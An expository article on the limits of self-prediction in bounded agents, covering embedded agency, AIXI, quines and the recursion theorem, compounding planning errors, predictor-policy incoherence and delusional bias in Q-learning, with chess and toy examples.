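# Limits of self-prediction for bounded agents

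## Agents that plan with a model of themselves

Self-prediction means forecasting one's own later states and choices. Any agent that plans more than one step ahead has to do this in some form, because the value of an action now depends on what the agent does afterwards. Someone who buys a year's gym membership, for example, is predicting that they will keep going. A bounded agent, which has finite memory and computing time, makes these predictions with a simplified model of itself that can be wrong. Researchers in logic, economics, philosophy and agent foundations (the theoretical study of what it is to reason and choose) have studied how wrong the model must be and how its errors affect the agent's plans.

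A chess program with two minutes left on its clock can accept a draw or sacrifice a rook. The sacrifice wins if the program then finds ten exact moves in a row, and loses if it misses any of them. If a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, the sacrifice is worth 1 to a program that will play the line perfectly. But suppose that, with so little time, the program finds each move with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It then completes the line with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so it should take the draw. The sacrifice is the better choice only if the program finds each move with a probability above roughly 0.93. To choose correctly, the program has to know how well it will play over the next two minutes, as well as what the position is worth with perfect play.

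The numbers are invented, but real programs fail in much this way. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a neural network that plays chess without searching ahead. In overwhelmingly winning positions, it sometimes drifts between different winning plans and draws or even loses, because small chances of error accumulate as the game gets longer. Winning from these positions requires following through on a plan, which the network does not reliably do. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on xiangqi (Chinese chess), gives a model's chance of success over H moves as roughly the product of the H factors (1 − εₜ), where εₜ is the probability that the model errs at its t-th move.

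### Policies, self-models and options

A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a function from states to probability distributions over actions, and also allows a more general kind that takes the whole history as input. The general kind is safer here because a player's next move may depend on things a description of the board omits, such as how much time the player has used.

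Let π be the agent's real policy, mistakes included. A self-model is whatever the agent uses to forecast its own later states and choices, and π̂ is the policy that the self-model ascribes to the agent. V(π) is the expected value of what happens if the agent acts on π, and V(π̂) is what the expected value would be if it acted on π̂ in the same world. For tasks of fixed length, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the value of a policy at step h as the expected sum of rewards from h to the last step when the agent follows that policy throughout. A companion quantity, Q, fixes the present action and applies the policy only from the next step on:

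Q(s, a) = reward for taking a in s now + expected sum of later rewards under the policy.

A planner compares first moves by their Q-values. These should be computed under π, the policy it will actually follow, but the planner has only π̂, its prediction of that policy. After the rook sacrifice, V(π̂) is 1 and V(π) is 0.35, so the program overrates the move by 0.65 even if its model of the rules and its opponent is perfect.

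A compressed self-model treats some different states or dispositions of the agent as the same. For example, "I find the right move nine times out of ten" doesn't distinguish quiet positions from sharp ones, or a full clock from an empty one. This self-model can be accurate about the error rate and still not determine V(π), which also depends on how the errors are distributed. If they are independent, the ten-move line succeeds 35% of the time. If they all occur in the same one game in ten, it succeeds 90% of the time, and if every game contains exactly one error, it never succeeds. All three cases are consistent with a 90% success rate on each move. The xiangqi results show that this matters in practice, since errors there were not independent and wins clustered on particular positions.

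An option is a course of action still open to the agent, but "open" can mean several things. After the sacrifice, the ten-move win is physically possible because the rules allow every move in it, but the program may be unable to execute it. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* distinguishes an agent function, which maps everything perceived so far to an action, from the program that produces the actions on a machine M. Feasible(M) is the set of agent functions that some program on M can implement while producing each action on time. This set is much smaller than the set of computable functions, for which the right answer can come at any later time. For example, a chess program that searched every line to its end would choose perfect moves, but it would lose because it would run out of time.

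A policy is executable if it belongs to Feasible(M) for the agent's actual machine. The win is still executable by this standard, because the same computer could run a program with the ten winning moves written into it. The program now running has to find those moves, and how likely it is to do so depends on π. The same distinctions apply to option loss, which is the set of options that a choice closes, or their value. The sacrifice closes the draw in every sense, but leaves the win legally possible and, for this program, improbable.

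### The agent inside its environment

Standard theories of planning treat the agent as separate from the environment it plans about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this assumption with Alexei, a character who plays a video game. He interacts with the game only through the screen and controller, so for him it is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't part of the game.

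Emmy has no controller because she is part of the world she is trying to steer, and her choice of action is one more fact about that world. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot store an exact model of it. She is also made of the same material as everything else, so events can change her and she can change herself.

An agent in Emmy's position is an embedded agent. Demski and Garrabrant describe four features of such agents: they have no well-defined input and output channels, they are smaller than their environment, they can reason about and improve themselves, and their parts resemble the parts of their environment. They warn that these features are entangled and do not divide the subject into separate parts.

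Alexei has a formal counterpart in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, which considers every computable environment, favours the simpler ones and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI's formula alternates between sums over possible observations and maxima over possible actions. The maxima amount to a self-model because they encode the forecast that the agent will choose the best action at every later step. That forecast suits an agent with unlimited computation, but it is too optimistic for a program with two minutes on its clock. AIXI is also uncomputable, so it is not among the computable environments it considers. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because its actions respond to what it perceives, but nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite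 its policy.

The chess program is a mixed case. The board is outside it, as the game is outside Alexei, and the program interacts with the board only by receiving and making moves. But its deliberation also changes the game, because each second it uses to decide whether to enter the ten-move line comes off its clock and leaves less time to play the line.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) give a more formal version of Emmy in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. Their environment can run any algorithm and obeys the same local rule everywhere. One example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell's next state depends on its eight neighbours. The agent is a finite automaton that occupies a patch of the environment, reads inputs, updates an internal state and produces outputs. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the size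 of the internal state limits the automaton's capacity, so it cannot realise some sequences of inputs and outputs. They then consider an agent that seeks behaviour that is complex but predictable from its own past, and show that it can use its limited capacity for either aim. This result concerns the compressibility of behaviour and does not directly address a planner's self-model, but it suggests a trade-off for self-prediction, because capacity used for richer behaviour is not available for forecasting that behaviour.

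### What there is to predict

An agent may try to predict its next action, its later policy, or the options it will still have. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

An agent's forecast of its own next act is useful only if it comes before the decision or takes less computation than the decision. A chess program, for example, can predict its next move most reliably by finishing its deliberation, but by then it has already chosen the move.

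To forecast its later policy, the agent has to predict what it will do in situations it has not reached, with information it does not yet have and perhaps with less time. Most planning requires this, including the rook sacrifice. The agent can't safely assume that a move too hard to find now will be easy to find once the position is on the board and the search can go deeper. *Impartial Games* (2022) reports a counterexample from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program in which a neural network guides the search. In one position, the program had a forced win but failed to find it after exploring more than a million nodes of the search tree, because the network had steered the search away from the key move. Conventional alpha-beta search typically finds such a win almost at once. If the program had entered that position expecting to find the win there, a million nodes of extra search would not have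 been enough.

To forecast which options will remain, an agent needs knowledge of both the world and itself. The chess program might correctly list every legal continuation after the sacrifice and still overestimate its chance of playing the one that wins. Conversely, a self-model that predicted every move the program will actually play could omit the moves it could have played instead, which also belong to the option set.

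### Storage, time and feedback

One limit on these forecasts is storage. Demski and Garrabrant write that "An agent can't fit inside its own head," since a self-model complete in every detail would have to be as big as the agent.

Computing time is a separate obstacle, even when storage is ample. A chess program can store a full copy of its own source code in little space and still be unable to predict its move in a future position without running the code, which may take as long as playing the move. Finding the perfect move would take far longer. Russell and Subramanian remark that a program that computes the right chess move may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

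The last source is that a prediction can change the act it predicts. For instance, an agent that learns a forecast of its own choice can do the opposite.

These problems are worth distinguishing because they have different remedies. More memory eases the storage problem. Faster hardware only partly eases the time problem, because an agent that uses the extra speed to think harder also has more thinking to predict. Neither helps with an agent that is set on contradicting whatever forecast it hears. Limits of storage and time also do not make an agent unpredictable to everyone. A larger computer with a copy of the chess program and its clock could run the program ahead and read off the moves. The difficulty is for the program to predict its own moves with the same resources it needs to produce them.

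### Hibbard's self-modelling agents

Bill Hibbard proposed an early design that started from this difficulty in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (2014). He asked how an agent should value a change to itself, such as more memory or a faster processor. The usual recursion sets the value of a history h at u(h) + γ · max v(ha), where u is the utility of the history so far, γ discounts the future and the maximum runs over possible next actions a. This gives no good answer because it cannot represent that the agent will estimate v more accurately after an upgrade. The agent also cannot work out what its upgraded self would conclude. As Hibbard explains in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), it cannot use limited resources to compute what it would compute with greater ones, at least not before it has to act.

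Hibbard's agent evaluates its past actions by the utilities that actually followed them. At time t, for each earlier step i in its record, it adds up the utilities from i to t, discounting each by its distance from i. It divides the sum by 1 − γ^(t−i+1) so that values for short and long stretches are comparable. The agent adds these values to its record as though they were observations and looks for the program that best explains the extended record, weighing fit against length. That program models both the environment and how well the agent does in it. The agent uses it to predict the value that would follow each possible next action, and takes the action with the highest expected value. It plans only that one action, so it needs no assumption about what form it will have later.

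Hibbard again uses an example from chess. Ferreira found an approximate relation between a program's search depth and its playing strength, which lets one estimate the strength of a deeper-searching program before building it. The self-modelling agent is meant to learn a similar relation between its resources and its utility. Hibbard sees no circularity in an agent modelling itself this way, because with limited history and resources it will learn only approximate models. His 2015 version adds an action that means "choose at random", so that the agent can avoid being predictable to others.

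In the notation above, the design estimates V(π) directly from experience, without an explicit π̂. It therefore doesn't assume that every later choice will be the best one, because past mistakes have already lowered the recorded values. The design is weakest in new situations. An agent that has never been upgraded has no record of what follows an upgrade, so its estimate depends entirely on how well the learned program generalises. The 2014 paper gives a definition and an argument, but no experiment testing how well the program would generalise.

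Later designs give the self-model a larger role. Self-AIXI, a 2023 variant of AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes it as replacing planning entirely with an interaction between a self-model and an environment model. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use "self-prediction" for agents that predict their own actions along with what they will perceive, and so must learn about themselves as part of their universe. The guarantees for both designs rely on the strong condition that the possibilities the agent considers about itself include the truth.

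## Why a self-model leaves things out

Whether an agent's hypotheses about itself can include the truth depends partly on whether an exact self-model can fit inside the agent. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent is too small to contain one. With some qualifications, this is right about an agent's momentary state. A related argument is that a complete self-model would have to contain a model of itself, then a model of that model, and so on without end. This argument fails because some programs contain complete descriptions of their own code.

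### Counting states

Suppose an agent has n bits of memory and sets aside m of them for a record of its current state. The memory has 2ⁿ possible states and the record has 2ᵐ possible values, so each value stands for 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ states on average. If n = 20 and m = 8, for example, 1,048,576 states share 256 values, an average of 4,096 states per value. An agent that consults only the record can't tell which of these states it is in. No encoding can give every state its own value, because there are more states than values.

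The argument assumes that every combination of bits can occur. Suppose instead that ten of the 20 bits do the agent's work and the other ten always hold a copy of them. The copy is then an exact record of the whole memory, including itself, because the ten working bits and the copying rule together determine all 20. But the copy takes up half the memory, so the agent can be in only 1,024 different states. More memory eases the storage problem in the sense that it can make room for such a copy. If the agent keeps the old proportions as its memory grows, each record stands for more states. With n = 40 and m = 16, each stands for more than 16 million.

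The limit applies to what the agent can record inside itself at one time. The agent can still look up any bit of its memory, or save the entire memory to an outside disk. The copy would be exact, but it would describe the state the agent was in when it made the copy.

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proves a counterpart of this limit for physical systems. No observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer, whether the system is classical or quantum and whether it evolves deterministically or at random. A simple case shows the connection with counting. If two states of the whole system differ only outside the observer, the observer is in the same state in both, so nothing in it at that moment marks the difference. For an agent with a self-model, the observer is the part that holds the record, and the system is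 the whole agent. The result does not apply to someone who measures the agent from outside.

### Programs that contain their own code

The argument from endless nesting seems to rule out any complete self-description, but a quine is a counterexample. A quine is a program that takes no input and prints its own source code. The trick also works in English:

Write the following words, then write them again in quotation marks: "Write the following words, then write them again in quotation marks:"

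Anyone who follows this instruction ends up writing the instruction itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, give a one-line quine in the programming language Python that has the same structure:

`c: str = 'c: str = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

The text in quotation marks is a template of the whole program with one gap, marked %r. The print instruction at the end fills the gap with the template itself, quotation marks included, and the result is the program's full text. Because the gap stands in for the copy, the template doesn't need to contain a smaller copy of itself, with a smaller copy inside that.

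John von Neumann used the same idea in the late 1940s to explain how a machine could reproduce. His machine has a constructor that builds whatever a blueprint describes, a copier that duplicates blueprints without interpreting them, and a controller. The blueprint describes these three parts but not itself. The controller directs the copier to duplicate the blueprint and the constructor to build a new machine from one copy, then attaches the other copy to the new machine. With its own blueprint, the new machine is complete and can repeat the process.

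These examples follow from Kleene's second recursion theorem. For any computable function f that maps every program to a program, there is a program e that computes the same thing as f(e). Suppose f(x) is a program that contains the text of x and performs some task on that text, such as counting its characters or searching it for errors. Then e performs the task on its own text. This works for any computable task, of which printing is the simplest.

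A program can also read its own code without storing a second copy. *The expressiveness of quasiperiodic and minimal shifts of finite type* (2018) uses the technique behind Kleene's theorem to design a set of tiles that simulates itself. To get a bit of its own program, the Turing machine laid out in these tiles moves its reading head to where the program is written and reads the bit.

### Code and current state

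A program can contain a full description of its own source code without contradicting the counting argument, because the code is a single fixed text. A programmer writing a quine can choose the text and its description together so that they match, and the program never has to distinguish that text from any other. But a record of an agent's current n-bit memory has to distinguish between as many as 2ⁿ states, and the state changes as the agent runs.

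A chess program might hold its complete source code and still have no complete record of its current state, which includes the time left on its clock, a half-finished search and a table of the positions it has evaluated so far. Two runs of the same code can hold different tables and choose different moves. If the program received no outside input, it could work out its current state from its code, its starting state and a step counter. But its state also depends on the opponent's moves and the clock readings, so it would have to store those too. Working out the state would also take time, and the state would have changed by the end of the calculation.

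In systems that learn, even more of what matters lies outside the programmer's code. Explaining why a neural network fails at a task requires the connection strengths that its learning rule produced, as well as the rule itself. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues argue that for a language model to modify itself completely, its self-description would have to cover its parameters (the numbers set by training) and the mechanisms that run them. They add that the description need not be an uncompressed copy of every parameter.

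### Testing a proof of limited self-awareness

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, use the nesting argument to prove that no agent can be fully aware of itself. They count an agent as aware of a process if it observes the process and models it predictively. They assume, among other things, that agents have limited computing resources and that every process uses at least a minimum amount. If a process were aware of itself, they argue, its awareness would be part of the process, so it would have to be aware of that awareness too, and so on. It would have to produce infinitely many results with finite resources, so no process can be aware of itself.

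Quines show that this step doesn't follow. The chain requires infinite resources only if each level needs separate work, and in a quine one template covers every level. A quine has only its own code, whereas awareness as Brcic and Yampolskiy define it also requires observation and prediction. But they say the model should be simpler than the process it describes, which weakens the argument further. A simplified model can cover its own operation with one entry, such as "a tenth of my time goes on modelling myself", without another model for each level.

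From this step, Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that every agent has internal processes it is unaware of. They draw a graph with an arrow from each aware process to the process it is aware of. If a process has no arrow pointing to it, the agent is unaware of that process. If every process has an arrow pointing to it, they treat a connected group of processes as one larger process and apply the nesting argument to that.

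This second case can arise only if some arrows form a loop, because a finite graph without loops has at least one process with no arrow pointing to it. Brcic and Yampolskiy leave open whether awareness can run in loops. If it can't, their theorem holds without the nesting argument, but otherwise the theorem depends on that argument and remains unproved. Their table of results lists the theorem as a proof sketch.

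The counting argument shows that some differences between an agent's states go unrecorded, but it does not show that any process goes entirely unrecorded. For instance, an agent running eight processes could use eight bits to record whether each one is on or off. It would then have some information about every process, though not much about any of them.

### The cost of running oneself

An agent that knows its own code still has to work out what the code will do. Similarly, Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent smaller than the world might know the true physics and initial conditions but be able to infer their consequences only very roughly.

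A chess program that runs a copy of itself to predict its move gets the forecast no sooner than it could have decided. With less time left on its clock, it may then choose a different move from the one its copy chose. A program that simulates itself as part of making a decision has a worse problem, because an exact simulation has to include the simulating step. Let t be the time that the whole decision takes, including a full simulation of that decision, and let c be the time taken by everything else the program does. If simulating a process takes at least as long as running it, then

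t ≥ t + c,

which is impossible for any finite t if c is greater than zero. The program starts a simulation in which a simulated program starts a simulation, and it never gets as far as deciding. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, two agents fall into the same kind of infinite loop if each tries to predict the other by running its computation.

The loop ends if the program cuts off the simulation. Zhang and colleagues describe a function that simulates any given program for at most T steps. They need the limit so that the function returns an answer for every program, including programs that never halt. They then use the recursion theorem to obtain a program that simulates its own behaviour up to that limit, a construction that the logician Nigel Cutland called "introspection".

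A program of this kind finishes, but its simulation covers only its own beginning. Suppose the program simulates its first 1,000 steps (T = 1,000), and each takes ten real steps to simulate. The simulation then takes 10,000 steps, and the 1,000 it reproduces all come from the early part of the simulation. Any decision that waits for the result comes after step 10,000, so the simulation doesn't reach it. Raising T doesn't help, because the simulation still takes ten times as many steps as it covers.

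In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2024) uses Kleene's theorem to prove that, without such a cutoff, an entire universe can simulate itself exactly, provided that a computer could calculate how the universe evolves and that the universe contains a universal computer (one that can run any program). The simulated universe contains the same computer running the same simulation, and this nesting never ends. The result doesn't conflict with the counting argument, because Wolpert's computer can extend its memory by any finite amount as often as it needs to. The simulation also runs more slowly than the universe that contains it, so people watching it would see their own past and get no forecast.

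These computing requirements apply when the agent has to reproduce its own computation step by step. Sometimes it can take a shortcut. For example, a chess program can predict its move at once if the position has only one legal move, however long it would otherwise have spent searching. But no general method finds such a shortcut for every program. The agent can also simulate a simpler version of itself, with a shallower search and no self-simulation. This avoids the loop, but the predicted policy π̂ belongs to a weaker program than the one that will play.

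### When compression is harmless

An agent that can't hold an exact self-model has to choose which details to leave out. The compression is lossless if the record still determines the agent's exact state. An m-bit record can do this only if the agent can reach no more than 2ᵐ states, as in the example where ten bits always copy the other ten. Otherwise the compression is lossy, and at least two reachable states share a record.

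Lossy compression can still be harmless. Suppose the 12 unrecorded bits in the first example are scratch space that the agent clears before every decision. Each value of the eight-bit record then covers 4,096 states, but the record omits nothing that affects what the agent does next. The amount a record leaves out, measured by the number of states it merges, is therefore a poor guide to how much the omission matters.

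A self-model can merge two states without harming a plan if the agent would behave the same way from both, whatever it perceives along the way, and if that behaviour would have the same consequences. Suppose a chess program switches to a quick, shallow search when it has less than ten seconds left. Merging "eleven seconds left" with "nine seconds left" doesn't meet the first condition because the program may choose different moves in the two states. Merging a delivery robot's "full battery" and "nearly flat battery" states may not meet the second. The robot may set off along the same street and send the same commands to its motors in both states, but with the nearly flat battery it won't arrive.

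Whether a merger is harmless also depends on how far ahead the agent plans. If a chess program plays its first ten moves from a stored list of openings, its search settings don't affect its moves until the list runs out. A self-model that ignores the settings will predict the first three moves correctly but may be wrong about the twentieth. Running time can matter too. Two memory states might lead to the same move, but if one makes the search slower, the program will have less time for later moves.

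The good regulator theorem, a 1970 result in control theory by Conant and Ashby, gives a related standard for compression. As Brcic and Yampolskiy summarise it, the simplest optimal regulator of a system must behave as an image of that system under a homomorphism, a mapping that can merge states but preserves how one state leads to another. An optimal regulator can therefore ignore many details of the system, as long as its merged states keep matching the system's states as the system changes. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the theorem covers only optimal control, and that a regulator can be good enough without being optimal. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a bounded agent's self-model has merged the right states, even if the model serves the agent fairly well.

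An agent can also keep several models of itself and switch to a more detailed one when needed. A chess program might plan most of the game using its average error rate, but use a model of its own search in sharp positions. Demski and Garrabrant note that models at different levels don't correspond exactly and may contradict one another, so the agent has to translate between them and decide when the coarser one is good enough. It can't decide this from the coarse model alone, because that model no longer contains the differences between the states it has merged. A designer with a larger computer could run the program forward from each of those states and compare the results.

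## How a wrong forecast of one's own later choices distorts a plan

A self-model that merges the wrong states predicts a policy π̂ that differs from the agent's real policy π, and the planner uses π̂ to evaluate its options. Even a small difference at each step can matter, because one unexpected choice can put the agent in a situation the rest of the plan did not account for.

### How small errors add up

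The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. For example, if a chess program's self-model predicts a 100% chance that the program will find the right move, and the program finds it 99% of the time, the distance between the forecast and the behaviour is 0.01.

Suppose that π̂ and π are never more than ε apart by this measure, whatever has happened so far, and that each step of a plan brings a reward between 0 and 1. To see how far apart V(π̂) and V(π) can be over H steps, imagine two copies of the agent in identical worlds, one acting on π and the other on π̂. We can match up their random choices so that, as long as the copies share the same history, the probability that they choose differently at the next step is at most ε. The probability that they have parted by step t is then at most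 tε. Copies that have not parted earn the same reward, and copies that have parted earn rewards at most 1 apart, so the expected rewards at step t differ by at most tε. Adding up the steps gives

|V(π̂) − V(π)| ≤ ε + 2ε + … + Hε = εH(H + 1)/2.

With ε = 0.01 and a plan of H = 20 steps, the forecast can be wrong by at most 2.1, when the largest possible total is 20. Doubling the plan to 40 steps raises this bound to 8.2, about four times as much. At 199 steps the bound equals the largest possible total, so for plans of that length or longer it gives no information about the error.

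When an agent's self-model leaves out its future mistakes, the forecast is further off if the agent can't recover from them. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and earns 1 for each correct step, but earns nothing more after its first mistake. A self-model that leaves out mistakes predicts a total of 20. An agent that errs on 1% of its steps earns 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99²⁰ on average, or about 18.03, so the forecast is 1.97 too high. If each mistake lost only that step's reward, the agent would earn 19.8 on average and the forecast would be 0.2 too high, about a tenth as much.

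In a chess game the reward comes only at the end, so only the probability that the two copies have diverged by the last move matters. For the ten-move line after the rook sacrifice, with an error rate of 0.1, this probability is at most 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. The program overrated the sacrifice by exactly this amount. The bound also requires the error rate ε to hold in the positions that the plan leads to, which may be sharper than those where the program measured it.

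A wrong estimate does not always lead to a wrong choice. Suppose a program can enter line A, where its real chance of winning is 0.6, or line B, where it is 0.5. It overestimates both chances by 0.3, so it compares 0.9 with 0.8 and correctly chooses A. Now suppose it corrects its estimate for A but not for B. It compares 0.6 with 0.8 and chooses B, so a more accurate self-model has led to a worse decision. Correcting both estimates would prevent this. If every estimate is within b of the true chance, the program's chance of winning in the line it chooses is at most 2b below its chance in the best line.

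### Too little confidence and too much

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which an agent chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it chooses three diamonds. If it starts with a heart, it gets 1 with probability ½, whatever it chooses afterwards. Every other sequence gives no reward.

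An agent that starts with a diamond has two more choices to get right. If it gets each one right with probability q, independently of the other, the diamond is worth q² and the heart is worth ½. The agent should therefore start with a diamond only if q is above about 0.71. But when it chooses the first card it has only a forecast of q, written q̂ here, and the forecast may be wrong in either direction:

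| Forecast q̂ | Real q | First card | Payoff it expects | Average payoff it gets | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | heart | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | diamond | 1 | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 1 | diamond | 0.64 | 1 | 1 |

The agent in the first row is fully capable of playing three diamonds, but it models its later choices as coin flips. It expects only 0.25 from the diamond, so it takes the heart and gives up half the payoff it could have had. The agent in the second row assumes it will make no mistakes, so it expects 1 but gets 0.36, less than it would have got from the heart. The third agent also underrates itself, but its forecast is still above 0.71, so it makes the right choice.

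The overconfident agent will notice over several games that it is winning less than it expected. The underconfident agent gets exactly the average payoff it expected, and it cannot learn from its results how it would have played after a diamond.

### Agents that copy a crowd

Douglas and colleagues use the game to explain why underconfidence can arise in agents built from predictive models. A designer trains a model on records of many players until it can predict what they do next. To turn the model into an agent, the designer has it predict what a player does in games that end in a win, and the agent does that.

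Suppose the recorded players chose every card at random. Half of them started with a diamond and a quarter of those won, so wins that began with a diamond make up one-eighth of the record. Half started with a heart and half of those won, so wins that began with a heart make up a quarter. Winning games are therefore twice as likely to have begun with a heart as with a diamond, so the agent starts with a heart two-thirds of the time.

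This prediction is correct for the recorded players but inaccurate for the agent itself. If the agent starts with a diamond, it will play two more, because every recorded win that began with a diamond continued that way. Its real q is therefore 1, but it chooses its first card as if q were ½.

Douglas and colleagues call this mismatch predictor-policy incoherence. A larger model or more games by the same players would not remove it, since the model already predicts those players perfectly. To measure it, they write G(π) for the policy that gives each action the probability it has among the games of π that end in success. The incoherence of π is then

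κ(π) = Σₛ D_KL(G(π)(a|s) ‖ π(a|s)),

where the sum runs over states s, and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution over actions a differs from another. The incoherence is zero if looking only at successful games makes no difference to what the policy is predicted to do.

The proposed remedy is to let the agent play, retrain the model on the agent's own games, and repeat. In the card game, the first agent starts with a diamond a third of the time. The model was first trained on games between random players, but this agent always follows a diamond with two more, so the retrained model predicts a certain win after a diamond. With exact training, the odds of starting with a diamond double in each round, so the probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9, and the agent's chance of winning rises from 2/3 to 17/18.

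Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining of this kind converges to an optimal policy and the incoherence falls to zero in the limit. The proof covers tasks with a finite number of states, actions and steps, and a single success-or-failure reward at the end. The first policy must also give every action some probability in every state, because the agent can't discover a winning move it never tries.

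They tested the remedy on noughts and crosses with a Decision Transformer, a neural network that learns from sequences of play and chooses its moves by predicting which ones would accompany a desired result. They trained it on all 255,168 possible games, set the desired result to a win and had it play an opponent that moved at random. A win scored 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. When the model moved first, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.82 after one round of retraining on its own games and to 0.83 after a second. When it moved second, its average score rose from 0.62 to 0.68 after the first round and stayed there after the second.

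These scores fit the theory, but measured incoherence did not fall steadily. For the first player, it fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. This does not contradict the proof, which establishes a fall only in the limit. But it means that the experiment shows better play more clearly than better self-prediction, and practice on its own games might have improved the network's play in ways unrelated to self-prediction. The network was also small, with 2.68 million parameters, and Douglas and colleagues left tests on full-scale language models for future work.

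In a second experiment, an agent copies experts who know more than it does. The experts open a padlock by setting 15 switches to a secret code. The first ten positions of the code are the same in every game, but the last five change. The experts always know the whole code, so in their recorded games the lock opens once they set the last switches. An agent trained on these games can learn the first ten positions but can only guess the other five. When it acts, it treats its own guesses as an expert's informed moves, so it predicts that the lock will open.

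Douglas and colleagues call this an auto-suggestive delusion, following earlier work by Ortega and others. Retraining the model on its own attempts cut the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predictions and the truth from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of locks it opened hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. The model had become much better at predicting whether its actions would work, but it still did not know the last five positions.

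### Values that no policy can deliver

The convergence proof for retraining allows the agent to adopt any policy. A bounded agent may be unable to combine the choices that its plan requires, even if it could make each of them separately. This problem affects Q-learning, a widely used method for learning the value of actions from experience. Suppose an agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards

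r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where γ discounts later rewards and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. As in AIXI's formula, the maximum amounts to a forecast that the agent will take the best-looking action when it gets there.

If the agent stores a separate number for every state and action, it can act on all these forecasts. In large problems, it computes the numbers from a formula with a limited set of adjustable parameters, such as a neural network. Adjusting the parameters to correct its choice in one state may alter its choice in another, so the agent cannot make some combinations of choices under any parameter setting.

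Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018), in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*, show that each Q-learning update picks the best next action separately, without checking whether any one policy available to the agent could make all the choices that the values rely on. If no such policy exists, the agent learns values for a policy it can't execute, an error they call delusional bias.

The main example has four states in a row and two actions, here called "forward" and "exit". Going forward leads to the next state or, from state 4, pays 2 and ends the episode. Exit ends the episode with no reward, except in state 1, where it pays 0.3 and has a 10% chance of taking the agent straight to state 4. An agent that could choose freely would go forward every time and get 2.

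This agent computes its values from two parameters, x and y:

| State | Value of forward | Value of exit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8x | y |
| 2 | 0.8x | 0 |
| 3 | −x | 0 |
| 4 | −x | y |

The agent takes whichever action has the higher value. It needs a positive x to go forward from state 2 and a negative x to go forward from state 3, so it can never walk the whole row. The best policy it can follow is to exit from state 1 and go forward if it lands in state 4, which is worth 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. Setting x = −2 and y = 0.5 produces this policy.

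Q-learning doesn't find it. The reward of 2 in state 4 pulls x down towards −2, which also raises the value of going forward from state 3. The update for state 2 is then calculated as if the agent will go forward from state 3, so it pushes 0.8x, and therefore x, back up. But a higher x lowers the value of going forward from state 3, which was the reason for the push. When the agent explores by acting at random half the time, the parameters settle near x = −0.235 and y = 0.279. In state 4, the estimated value of exit is then slightly higher than that of going forward (0.279 against 0.235), so the agent exits and misses the reward of 2. Its policy is worth 0.3, although it could have followed one worth 0.5.

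Lu and colleagues show that Q-learning finds the policy worth 0.5 if it leaves out the updates that assume incompatible choices, so the formula's inability to represent every value doesn't fully explain this loss. They also show that the order of training affects the error. If the agent trains on state 4 first and then works backwards in batches, it comes to value going forward from state 1 at 2, the value of a path it can't follow.

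In another of their examples, an agent trained to ignore all future rewards ends up with a better policy than one trained to count them in full, even when both are judged by total reward. The agent that counts future rewards does worse because it plans on making later choices that it can't make.

#### Keeping track of the assumptions

To fix this problem, Lu and colleagues propose storing each value with an "information set", the parameter settings under which the agent would make the choices that the value depends on. When the algorithm combines two values, it keeps only the settings in both sets. If none remain, it discards the combination and falls back on an alternative that it has stored. In the four-state example, no setting makes the agent go forward from both state 2 and state 3, so the algorithm discards a value that depends on both choices.

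Lu and colleagues prove that this method finds the best policy the agent can execute, as long as it stores values in a table and uses the formula only to limit which policies are allowed. In small grid worlds with randomly chosen features, standard methods learned policies worth nothing in 19 of 20 trials, while the new method came close to the best possible value. However, the method can require a lot of computation. For a formula of fixed complexity, the number of information sets grows only polynomially with problem size, but the algorithm must repeatedly check whether a set is empty. This check is easy for linear formulas but computationally intractable in general (NP-hard) for neural networks.

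*ConQUR* (Su, Ooi et al., 2020) replaces the exact check with a penalty. The penalty grows whenever the network gives another action a higher value than the one an earlier update assumed the agent would take in that state. The full method also trains several versions of the network's final layer in parallel, each with different assumptions about later choices, so that one bad early assumption doesn't determine the result.

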